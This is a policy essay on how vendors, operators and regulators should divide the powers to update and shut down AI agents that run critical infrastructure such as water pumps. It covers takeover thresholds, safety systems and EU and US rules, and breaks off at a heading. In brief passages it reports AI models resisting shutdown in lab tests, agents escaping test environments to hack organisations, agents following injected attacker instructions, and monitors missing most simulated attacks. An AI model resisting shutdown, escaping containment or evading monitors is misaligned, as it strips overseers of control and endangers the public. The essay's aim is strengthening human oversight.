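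After the handover, staff should not rely only on the sensors the agent was using, since a false reading may have caused the problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against vibration, temperature and voltage readings and what they see and hear themselves. In the pump case, someone should go and look at the reservoir.

The logs should include the agent's instructions, memory and commands. If the agent uses a hosted model, the utility should quickly ask the vendor and model developer to keep their records too, since these companies may delete old records on a schedule. Before restarting the agent, engineers need to know either what went wrong or how to prevent the problem from affecting the pumps again.

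### How early to take over

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to make sure every process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise setting thresholds for switching back, such as when the AI's output falls below performance or safety limits. The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for these thresholds, which depend on the plant.

For a reservoir, the calculation is fairly simple:

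takeover level = minimum level + (rate of fall × time needed to take over)

Suppose the reservoir holds 5,000 cubic metres and must stay above 60 per cent. On a hot afternoon with the pumps off, it loses 400 cubic metres an hour, or 8 percentage points. If older automation takes over at 62 per cent, it has 15 minutes to get the pumps running, which should be plenty. If a worker has to drive 45 minutes to the pumping station, the takeover level has to be at least 66 per cent:

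60 + (8 × 0.75) = 66

A higher threshold is safer, but it causes more unnecessary handovers and leaves the agent less room to save money by waiting for cheap electricity. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI can cause needless downtime and distract staff, who may then make mistakes. Good automatic fallback therefore benefits the utility commercially by letting it safely give the agent more freedom.

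Where pumps feed the pipes directly, without a reservoir, operators may have only seconds to react to a loss of pressure. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved. Even if a person approves each command, parts of the network that lose pressure within seconds still need automatic fallback.

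The agencies also want operators' existing safety and incident procedures to cover how an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. For the pump agent, the night shift's emergency manual should show where the switch is and what will run the pumps once the agent is off.

### Protection that works without the agent

A *safety instrumented system* is a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves or circuit breakers that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It acts without waiting for the main control system. In a chemical plant, it might cut off the feed to a reactor when the pressure gets too high. Many waterworks have simpler devices for the same purpose, such as a float switch that stops a pump before it runs dry.

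Safety systems protect people and equipment even if the agent, the ordinary controllers and the staff have all made mistakes. They may not protect the service, because a float switch that saves a pump also stops it from delivering water. The utility should therefore set its takeover thresholds so that the older automation acts well before the safety system has to.

International standards rate safety functions by how often they fail when needed. At safety integrity level 2, a function that operators need no more than about once a year should fail less than once in every 100 times they need it.

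An AI agent could need that protection much more often. The faulty agent in the earlier testing example made one dangerous choice per 1,000 decisions, or about 105 a year. If all of these reached a safety function that failed one time in 100, about one a year would get through. This is a rough estimate, because the standard rating doesn't apply to such frequent use, but it shows why a safety system cannot make an unreliable agent acceptable.

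CISA and ASD's ACSC say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agent should also be unable to change the safety system's limits, and its vendor's update channel should not reach that system.

A 2017 attack showed why this separation matters. Hackers used malicious software now known as Triton to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming. The attack went wrong and caused the controllers to shut down the plant, which led its owners to discover the intrusion.

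### A switch inside the plant

In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so stopping an agent should not depend on it obeying an instruction. An agent with a more ordinary fault, such as being stuck in a loop or having misread its instructions, may not respond to "stop" either.

A stop button on the vendor's website needs the internet, the vendor's servers and a working login. A storm that cuts the plant's connection could disable the button while an agent on a local computer keeps running the pumps. An intruder who controls the vendor's servers could also disable the button deliberately.

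Sending a stop command as an update is worse still. If attackers have hijacked the update channel, the utility would be sending the command through a channel they control. Even without an attack, the vendor would have to prepare and sign the update while the reservoir's water level was falling.

The vendor's remote stop is still a useful addition, especially if the vendor discovers a fault that no utility has noticed. But the utility needs its own switch that staff can use with every outside connection unplugged.

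### The October 2026 practices for agents out of control

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their AI models had got out of test environments and hacked real organisations. On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general.

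The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight. One example is an agent that manipulates physical actuators, the devices that move equipment, without authorisation. A pump agent that opened a valve outside its permissions could fit this definition.

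The ten practices ask the organisation to do the following:

- **Prepare.** Give agents only the access they need, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to block, contain or terminate them quickly. Write a policy that sets the response to defined scenarios, enforce it automatically, and run drills.
- **Detect.** Monitor for unexpected activity, and make sure that the monitors themselves work and are secure.
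- **Respond.** Keep and analyse the evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover.** Check and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume.
- **Report.** Work with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

In the guidance, federal agencies recommend that executives, once they know the risks, be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors and warn companies not to rely solely on other AI systems to restrain their models.

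For a pump agent, both the vendor and the utility could be "the organisation", and each might assume that the other had built the means to stop it. The guidance leaves them to settle who is responsible.

An agent that follows hidden instructions from an attacker does not count as the source of a control incident, because somebody instructed it. NIST, NSA and CISA would treat the attack as the main cause. This distinction matters for the investigation, but a shift worker can't make it while a reservoir is emptying, so the first steps of the stop should be the same whether an attacker instructed the agent or it acted on its own.

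### Automatic shutdown by the developer

OpenAI rebuilt its emergency procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It now has a central system that tracks and stops models across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system of the same name halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is fail-safe, so it also stops the models' output if it breaks down.

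Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. Axios reports that an AI monitor reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

Some stops are already automatic. At OpenAI, work halts without a human decision if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Axios quotes the company's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

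This is good protection for a research laboratory, where stopping a model means losing some computing time. It would help a water utility much less, because Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, not equipment at a customer's plant. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors most external uses of its models, but a utility could not assume that this included its pump agent.

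Thirty minutes is also a long time in a plant, because a pump agent that makes a decision every five minutes would make six more while the developer's staff examined the alarm. The staff could see the model's reasoning but probably not the state of the reservoir. Halting the model would also not close a valve that it had already opened.

AI monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a monitor was given 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Monitors have probably improved since then, but a plant's own limits on pressure and reservoir levels work even if nobody has noticed anything suspicious in the model's reasoning.

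If a developer shut down a model that 200 utilities used, all 200 would have to switch to their fallbacks at the same time. A company that provides emergency staff to 20 small waterworks might be able to help only two or three of them that day.

### How well does manual control work?

Several cyberattacks have forced staff to switch from ordinary automation to manual operation at short notice. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that maintains water pressure for two townships. An alarm sounded, the crew began running the station manually, and customers still had water.

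In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The hackers had also damaged the remote-control equipment, so staff still had to operate some breakers by hand two months later.

Manual control can also reduce output. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, its smelters kept running with more manual work, but its output of extruded products, such as window frames, fell to about half the normal level in the first days.

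Other companies have stopped a service because they did not know how far a problem had spread. In May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the whole pipeline for five days as a precaution. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that AI makes such "excessive system-wide suspension" more likely, since it can be hard to see why an AI system acted as it did and what it affected.

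These cases suggest that manual control can work, but none of them involved taking over from an AI agent. The crews knew their equipment from daily work. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A crew that has watched an agent run the pumps for five years may do much worse at running them by hand than the crew in Aliquippa did.

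Regular drills are the obvious remedy. A utility could switch the agent off for one shift a month, time the handover, and check whether the reservoirs stay above their limits. It should hold some drills at night and in hot weather, when taking over is hardest, with the agent ready to resume if the crew struggles. At one drill a month, each crew in a utility with five crews would practice only about twice a year, so the utility might also need simulator sessions.

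## What do current laws and official guidance assign to each party?

No current law fully divides the powers to update and stop an AI agent between the vendor, the operator and the regulator. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. From December 2027, it will require vendors to build a way to stop high-risk AI and to correct or disable it when it is faulty, and it will require operators to suspend it if it becomes dangerous. Official guidance gives operators more control than any of the laws do, but it is voluntary.

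| Rules | Binding? | Mainly addressed to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | No | Operators | December 2025 |
| Guidance on agentic AI | No | Model developers, vendors and operators | May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI | Yes | Vendors and operators | From 2 December 2027; some products from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Vendors | From 11 December 2027; reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |
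| EU NIS2 Directive | Yes, through national laws | Medium-sized and large operators | National laws were due in October 2024 |
| US electricity reliability standards | Yes | Power companies | In force |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | Operators whose infrastructure AI controls | Since April 2025 |

### The advice on contracts

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to settle most questions of control when they buy a product. They recommend that the contract or purchasing terms cover these points:

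- **Disclosure.** The vendor explains in detail which AI features the product has, what software it contains and where its models are hosted.
- **Warnings.** The vendor tells the operator if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes beyond the usual notice of security flaws. The pump agent's vendor would have to report that the agent lets reservoirs run low in a heatwave, even if no attacker could exploit the fault.
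- **Connection.** The operator asks whether the product can run on site, or without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud.
- **Disabling AI features.** The contract sets the conditions for switching certain features on or off and gives control of this to the operator.

The last point would give the utility a real shutdown power, but only if the vendor agrees to it. A national power company can probably insist on this. A small waterworks that buys a standard product may have to accept the vendor's terms, and the guidance does not help it if the vendor refuses.

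The agencies also want operators to agree on roles with the AI system's manufacturer, the supplier of the plant's equipment and any integrator, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident. They do not say which company should have which role, but they do say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. If an AI system only makes recommendations, staff can put these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it changes the control logic itself, the operator should build in points at which a person has to intervene.

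### The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

CISA (2026) announced the second document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, on 1 May. It deals mainly with agents built on large language models. Its advice on design is for developers, its advice on building agents is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deploying and running them is for vendors and operators.

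ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that developers and vendors build a way to roll an agent back to a known good version, and that vendors and operators decide when to reduce an agent's autonomy or access after a failure. A utility that follows this advice can therefore take permissions away from its pump agent, but it depends on the vendor for a working copy of last month's version.

The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent should not carry out a high-impact action without prior approval. Organisations should also name who is responsible for errors, and their policies should define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

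The most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out using a language model to run a town's pumps. The December guidance is more permissive and allows some active control of equipment if a person is involved. A utility that wants to use such an agent and critics who oppose it could therefore both cite official guidance.

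Some organisations have already gone further than either document recommends. According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, the May document warns that agents now operate in critical infrastructure, mostly with more access than their owners can safely monitor. The low-risk rule is sensible while testing methods are this immature, but it doesn't cover which powers those organisations should take back first.

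### Does the EU AI Act cover the pump agent?

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI. This includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

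The pump agent seems to qualify as a safety component because a failure that emptied a reservoir would endanger people's health, though its vendor would probably describe it as a way to save electricity. The vendor could reply that older automation takes over at 62 per cent, so a failure endangers nobody. It could also point to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the original Act, which describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A system that monitors water pressure fits that description better than one that runs the pumps.

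The vendor makes this assessment first, much as a carmaker decides whether an update affects an approval. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but a vendor that uses the exemption must document its reasoning, which the authorities can request. A vendor that decides its agent is not a safety component at all seems to have no such duty, so the regulator might never learn that anyone considered the question.

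### Later dates, and a long exemption for older systems

The duties for AI in critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The delay happened largely because technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, only in October 2026.

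The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. According to the European Union, one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. So if the vendor sells its pump agent to one utility in November 2027, it can sell the same agent to the other 199 utilities in 2029 without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those sold to some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

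This gives vendors a reason to avoid improving a product's design, or to describe a significant change as minor. But the exemption may not last long for an agent on a hosted model, because switching to a new model could well count as a significant change.

### Who must stop, correct or suspend high-risk AI

Once the duties apply, the vendor must design the system so that the operator's staff can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor to enable staff, "as appropriate and proportionate", to override or reverse the system's output and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

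The Act does not specify where the stop button must be, so a button on the vendor's website might satisfy it, even though a storm could cut the connection. The Act also refers to a safe state of the AI system, not of the infrastructure it controls. An agent that stops sending commands has halted safely in this sense, even if the reservoir it was filling continues to empty.

If a vendor has reason to think that its product breaks the Act, the vendor must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. The vendor must also inform the operators, but the Act doesn't require it to ask them first.

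The operator has a separate duty to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the text of Article 26 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It must also tell the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. At a waterworks, this would mean telling affected staff before an agent started running the pumps.

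The European Commission's *Article 79* describes how a national authority evaluates a system that presents a risk and, if the system breaks the Act, requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't do so in time, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The law firm CMS says authorities can also require companies to deal with risks from a system that fully complies. This power is useful for agents, since an agent could meet every documented requirement and still run the reservoirs too low.

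According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI in infrastructure start 16 months after that date. Until then, an authority that investigates a pump agent will find few specific duties that the vendor could have broken.

Model developers have fewer obligations towards the utility. The Act requires a written agreement between the vendor of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model, tools or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment introduced fines for breaking this rule. However, the rule doesn't explicitly require notice before a model is changed or retired, and the utility is not a party to the agreement.

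Supervision is also split between the Commission and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but the amendment leaves those in critical infrastructure to national authorities. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If a fault in such a model affected pumps in Spain and Poland, both countries' authorities could act against the pump agent, but only the Commission could enforce the Act against the model.

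### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, vendors must fix security flaws without delay and provide the fixes for free, except for some tailor-made products. They must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a vendor whose product installs security updates automatically must turn this feature on by default, but give users an easy way to turn it off and let them postpone updates temporarily. The owner of a connected doorbell will therefore have a clearer legal right to delay an update than the owner of a car, because the Act excludes cars with EU type approval and UN Regulation 156 does not give drivers this right.

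Under a recital in the Act, the rule on automatic updates does not apply where users wouldn't expect them, especially in critical and industrial environments where an update could interfere with operations. A vendor of industrial equipment can therefore leave installation entirely to the utility.

Vendors must also separate security fixes from new functions where technically feasible. A utility could then close a security hole in the pump agent's surrounding code without accepting a new way of scheduling pumps. Security fixes to the model itself will be much harder to separate, because retraining it to resist hostile instructions may also change its other decisions.

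The Act covers remote processing only if the product needs it to work and the vendor either designed the software for it or is responsible for that software's development. Another company's hosted model may therefore not be covered. The right to postpone updates would then apply to the program on the utility's computer, but not to the model it depends on.

### What NIS2 requires of operators

NIS2 is the EU's directive on cyber security in essential services, including energy, transport and water. It generally covers organisations with at least 50 staff, so many small waterworks are exempt.

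Operators must manage risks from their suppliers, handle security flaws and plan how to keep the service running. Managers must approve these measures and can be held liable for breaches. After a significant incident, the operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If a bad update to the pump agent caused a serious interruption, the utility would have to report it even though the vendor wrote the update.

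NIS2 makes the operator responsible for the agent's security but gives it no particular power over the vendor. The authorities can issue binding instructions to an operator. As a last resort against the most important operators, they can seek to suspend a service's authorisation or temporarily bar a chief executive from management duties. Suspending a waterworks' authorisation would be a drastic way to stop its software, so an instruction to disconnect the agent is much more plausible.

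### Change control in American power companies

The United States has binding rules for electricity, which NERC writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The rules apply to the high-voltage grid and large power plants, but generally not to local distribution. They are stricter for systems whose loss could do more damage.

For more important systems, the power company must keep a record of installed software, its versions and its security patches. It must authorise any change that departs from this record and check that the change has not weakened security controls. For the most important control centres, it must also test changes before installing them, where technically feasible. Before installing software, it must verify the file's source and integrity if the vendor provides a way to do so.

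This gives power companies much more authority over updates than Regulation 156 gives a bus company. But the record lists only installed software, so it doesn't change when an agent's hosted model does. The company could comply with the standard without knowing that its agent now behaves differently.

A separate rule on patches gives companies up to 35 days to assess a new security patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. A company can leave a known flaw unpatched for 70 days and still comply. That looks like a long time now that AI can turn published flaws into working attacks within minutes, although a power company may have good reasons not to restart a control system in midsummer.

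The standards also require a power company to be able to see when a vendor is connected remotely and to cut the connection. Since 1 April 2026, similar rules have applied to less critical sites that allow remote vendor access. Companies also need a purchasing plan that covers several matters, including the vendor's duty to report security incidents. But the standards don't bind vendors or require power companies to renegotiate existing contracts.

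### American water utilities and Montana's law

Water utilities have no equivalent federal standards for software changes. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks, including cybersecurity risks, and prepare emergency plans. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when inspecting waterworks, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations challenged it in court. For an American waterworks, most questions about updating or stopping the pump agent therefore depend on the contract.

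Montana has a law specifically about infrastructure controlled by AI, the Right to Compute Act of April 2025. The original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, but the legislature removed that requirement. The enacted law requires an operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking account of a recognised framework such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this requirement.

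An operator in Montana can therefore comply without having an off switch. It can also connect the agent before writing the policy, although a system that runs pumps should have the policy first. The rest of the law requires any government restriction on the private use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That could make it harder for a Montana regulator to order an AI system shut down as a precaution.

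### Britain's proposed emergency powers

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would bring large data centres under the country's cyber security rules and let ministers direct regulated organisations to take specific steps against a threat to national security. The government gave isolating high-risk systems as an example. A minister could presumably use this power to make a water company disconnect the AI agent that controls its pumps.

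The bill concerns network security and was not written for AI agents. It might not apply when an agent malfunctions but there is no attacker or threat to national security. An explicit emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems would go further, but it still appears to be only a proposal.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious harm, including the loss of water or energy supplies. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

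Closing a data centre would also be a crude way to stop one dangerous model, because it would cut off every other service in the building, possibly including the models that other utilities use to run their equipment.

### Powers, holders and gaps

The table shows who holds the main powers under the binding rules. The EU column assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties and the Cyber Resilience Act already apply.

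| Power | European Union | US high-voltage grid | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a change | Vendor, with a new assessment after a substantial modification | Power company, for installed software | Changes to a hosted model can escape both |
| Postpone or refuse it | User, for automatic security updates | Power company, if it reduces the risk in another way | Neither right keeps a retired hosted model available |
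| Reverse it | Whoever has a working copy | Whoever has a working copy | Only the voluntary guidance asks vendors to provide for rollback |
| Stop one agent | Operator, using means that the vendor must provide | Power company | The switch may depend on the vendor's servers |
| Cut the vendor's access | Operator, as part of its security measures | Power company, which must be able to do so | US water utilities have no such federal rule |
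| Withdraw the product everywhere | Vendor; national authorities in their own countries | Vendor | The vendor need not check that operators can manage without it |
| Permit a restart | Not clearly assigned | Power company | No AI-specific test for restarting safely |

### A worked conflict: the vendor withdraws the agent

Suppose it is July 2028 and a utility in the EU uses the pump agent, which counts as high-risk. At 14:00, the vendor writes that forged sensor readings can make the agent empty a reservoir, so it is withdrawing the product and will disable every copy at 15:00. The utility's reservoir is 70 per cent full and must stay above 60 per cent. With the pumps off, it loses 8 percentage points an hour.

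The vendor's word "withdrawing" is misleading because the vendor is announcing both a withdrawal and a recall, as the AI Act defines them. *Withdrawal* means keeping a product from reaching more customers, while *recall* includes disabling copies already in use. The vendor's letter also gives the utility reason to believe that the agent is dangerous, so the utility has to suspend it and inform the authorities. National water law and the utility's own continuity plan still require the utility to maintain the supply.

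These duties do not conflict if older automation can take over. Staff block the agent's commands at 14:05, the older automation starts the pumps, and the utility pays a little more for electricity that weekend.

Now suppose that the utility never configured the old program for its new pumps, and that the nearest worker needs two hours to reach the station and start them by hand. The result depends on when the agent stops:

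| Agent stops at | Level when the worker starts the pumps at 16:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 70 − (8 × 2) = 54 per cent | Below the minimum for 45 minutes |
| 15:00 | 70 − (8 × 1) = 62 per cent | Stays above the minimum |

The second row assumes that the agent holds the reservoir at 70 per cent for the extra hour. This may be safer if staff watch every command and disconnect the sensors an attacker could reach. But the Act's duty to suspend has no exception for maintaining supply. It also sets no deadline in hours, so a court might accept an orderly handover, though the utility could not be sure of this on Friday afternoon.

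The vendor has more freedom because the Act lets it choose the appropriate remedy. It could restrict the agent's permissions and disable each copy only when the utility confirms that something else is running the pumps, but the Act doesn't require this. If the vendor instead disabled the hosted agent at 14:00 without warning, the utility would have no say in the decision.

A national authority has to evaluate the system before it orders a correction, and it can then give the company up to 15 working days to comply. The reservoir reaches its minimum 75 minutes after the pumps stop, so the authorities could not settle the matter in time.

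## Which party should hold which power?

The operator should approve updates to any AI agent that controls its equipment, and its staff should always be able to stop that agent from inside the plant. The vendor should write and sign the updates. A regulator should approve the limits within which the agent works and have emergency power over products that many operators share. An agent that only gives advice needs much less supervision, and its vendor can usually update it automatically. This division of powers depends on whether anyone can test an update properly and whether something else can run the equipment while the agent is off.

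There are four basic ways to divide control:

| Arrangement | Who approves an update | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor control | Vendor | Vendor, from its own servers |
| Operator control | Operator | Operator's staff |
| Prior approval | Regulator, before release | Regulator, by suspending its approval |
| Shared control | Different parties for different kinds of change | Several parties, under rules they agree in advance |

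### Vendor control

A vendor can see how its agent behaves at every customer. If the pump agent misreads one type of sensor at three utilities, the vendor can find the pattern and repair the fault at all 200 before the others notice anything. The vendor also employs programmers, which a small-town waterworks usually doesn't. Carmakers have roughly this role under UN Regulation 156. Few people seem to openly advocate vendor control of AI agents in infrastructure. Operators mostly end up with it by buying a standard product and accepting the terms.

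The main objection to vendor control is that the vendor doesn't know the plant and isn't accountable for the water supply. It may not know that one reservoir serves a hospital, or that a pump is out for repair this week. A defender could reply that staged rollouts catch most mistakes and that the fear of losing customers deters carelessness. That is a fair reply for honest mistakes that show up quickly, but it doesn't address a hijacked update channel or a government order.

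Operators also cannot easily check what a vendor tells them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares operators with airlines, which do not build their aircraft either. But an airline has its own maintenance engineers and flight data, and independent investigators examine its accidents. A utility cannot inspect the model inside its agent, so it has to rely on the provider's account.

### Operator control

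The operator knows its plant and has staff on site. Wam Voster, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, wants an override "accessible only to authorized operators", according to ICTbusiness' *AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*. He expects misconfigured AI to shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, possibly because of something as ordinary as a faulty update script.

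Many operators, however, struggle with basic security. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Much of the affected equipment either should never have been connected to the internet or had a default password or no password at all. A utility that hasn't changed the default password on a controller is unlikely to test a new AI model well.

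This objection is much stronger against update authority than against shutdown authority. Judging an update takes engineers and a test system, but a worker with a gauge can see that a reservoir is emptying. A weak operator can therefore keep the power to stop its agent and get help with approving updates.

Voster and Perez disagree about who should be able to use the shutdown switch. Perez wants equipment makers to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. This rule seems better inside a locked pumping station, where nearly everyone present works for the utility and pressing the control by mistake does little harm if older automation takes over. For commands that arrive over a network, it makes more sense to restrict use to authorised people, and Perez also wants the system to verify who sent a stop command and whether they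 had the authority to send it.

### Prior approval by a regulator

The best argument for prior approval is that a failed water supply harms people who never chose the agent and can't switch to another utility. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) proposes an independent review before release for AI with serious potential consequences, and renewed scrutiny after any material change. If a developer couldn't control the risks adequately, designated authorities could limit or suspend its work until independently reviewed evidence supported continuing.

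In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, proposes mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure, including a documented way for people to override consequential decisions and a log of everything the agent does on its own. She would give the federal agency responsible for each sector explicit authority and money to assess agents and set standards. Enforcing minimum requirements is a lighter form of control than approving every version of an agent.

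The obvious difficulty is staff. Suppose 40 vendors each send a monthly update, which makes 480 a year. A regulator has five examiners who work 220 days a year, and each update takes one examiner ten days. Together they can examine 110, so by December 370 updates are waiting. (These numbers are invented, as are those in all the calculations below.)

The regulator could review only new agents, replacement models and wider permissions. If each vendor makes two such changes a year, the same five examiners can finish the resulting 80 reviews. Vendors would then decide whether a change needs review, as carmakers do, so the regulator should also spot-check updates that vendors classed as routine.

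Outside reviewers could help too. According to Perez, Connecticut will run a voluntary pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state can approve up to five independent organisations to assess AI models against risk standards. If vendors choose and pay their reviewers, the reviewers have a reason to be lenient, so the regulator needs enough expertise to notice when an assessment is too lenient.

### Shared control

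Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that critical infrastructure needs a mixture of machine autonomy and human judgement that changes with the task. They describe four modes:

- **Fully automated.** The AI acts alone within fixed safety limits, for example to balance an electrical load within milliseconds.
- **Human on the loop.** The AI runs steady operations while a person watches and can take over.
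- **Human in the loop.** The AI needs a person's approval before each action with serious consequences, such as restoring a service.
- **Human in command.** People set the goals and limits, especially in a crisis that nobody foresaw.

One plant may use several modes at once. Sharma and Pursiainen write mainly about people and machines, but their principle also works for organisations. A party that needs three days to decide can approve a new model, but it can't be responsible for stopping a pump.

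*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on military AI, applies a similar idea to purchasing. The supplier would disclose how updates reach the system and what else the system depends on. The contract would let the buyer run a reduced safe mode, test the system independently and replace the supplier. A civilian oversight body would have technical expertise and could require exercises, but it would not operate the systems. The same limit is sensible for a water regulator.

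When several parties share control, it can easily happen that none of them exercises it. A participant in CSET's workshop called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives within a company toss to one another. The problem can be worse between companies. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary coalition to contain it. Perez recounts that one participant later said the coalition couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit.

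Perez proposes a plan, agreed before the agent goes into service, that binds every party whose help would be needed to stop the agent. The plan should give each power to a named party, because a shift worker still won't know whom to call if the vendor, the utility and the regulator are merely required to "coordinate".

### When is testing worth the delay?

A simple formula shows how long a utility can afford to test an update that repairs a security flaw. Testing is worth the delay as long as:

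q × c × B > h × T × E

The left side is the loss that testing can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the update is bad | 0.002 |
| c | Share of bad updates that testing catches | 0.8 |
| B | Loss from a bad update | $100 million |
| h | Daily chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw | 0.0005 |
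| T | Days of delay | To be found |
| E | Loss from an attack | $50 million |

Testing prevents an expected loss of 0.002 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $160,000. Each day of waiting costs 0.0005 × $50 million, or $25,000, so after 6.4 days the delay has cost as much as testing saves. If attackers start to use the flaw and h rises tenfold, each day of waiting costs $250,000 and the break-even point falls to about 15 hours.

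The best delay is often much shorter than the break-even point, which is the longest delay that can be justified. Suppose one day of testing catches 60 per cent of bad updates and five days catch 80 per cent. One day prevents $120,000 of expected loss and costs $25,000, for a net gain of $95,000. Five days prevent $160,000 but cost $125,000, for a net gain of $35,000. The utility should stop testing after the first day, even though the break-even point is still more than five days away.

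The least certain number is q. A small patch to ordinary code may well be bad only once in 500 times, but a replacement for the whole model could easily be ten times riskier, which would move the break-even point to 64 days. If an update repairs no security flaw, h is zero and the utility can test for as long as it likes.

Attacks are becoming more frequent, which shortens the time available. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which industrial incidents had risen by a factor of 1.7 and detection was slowing. If h rose by the same factor, the break-even point would fall from 6.4 days to 3.8.

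### Utilities that cannot test

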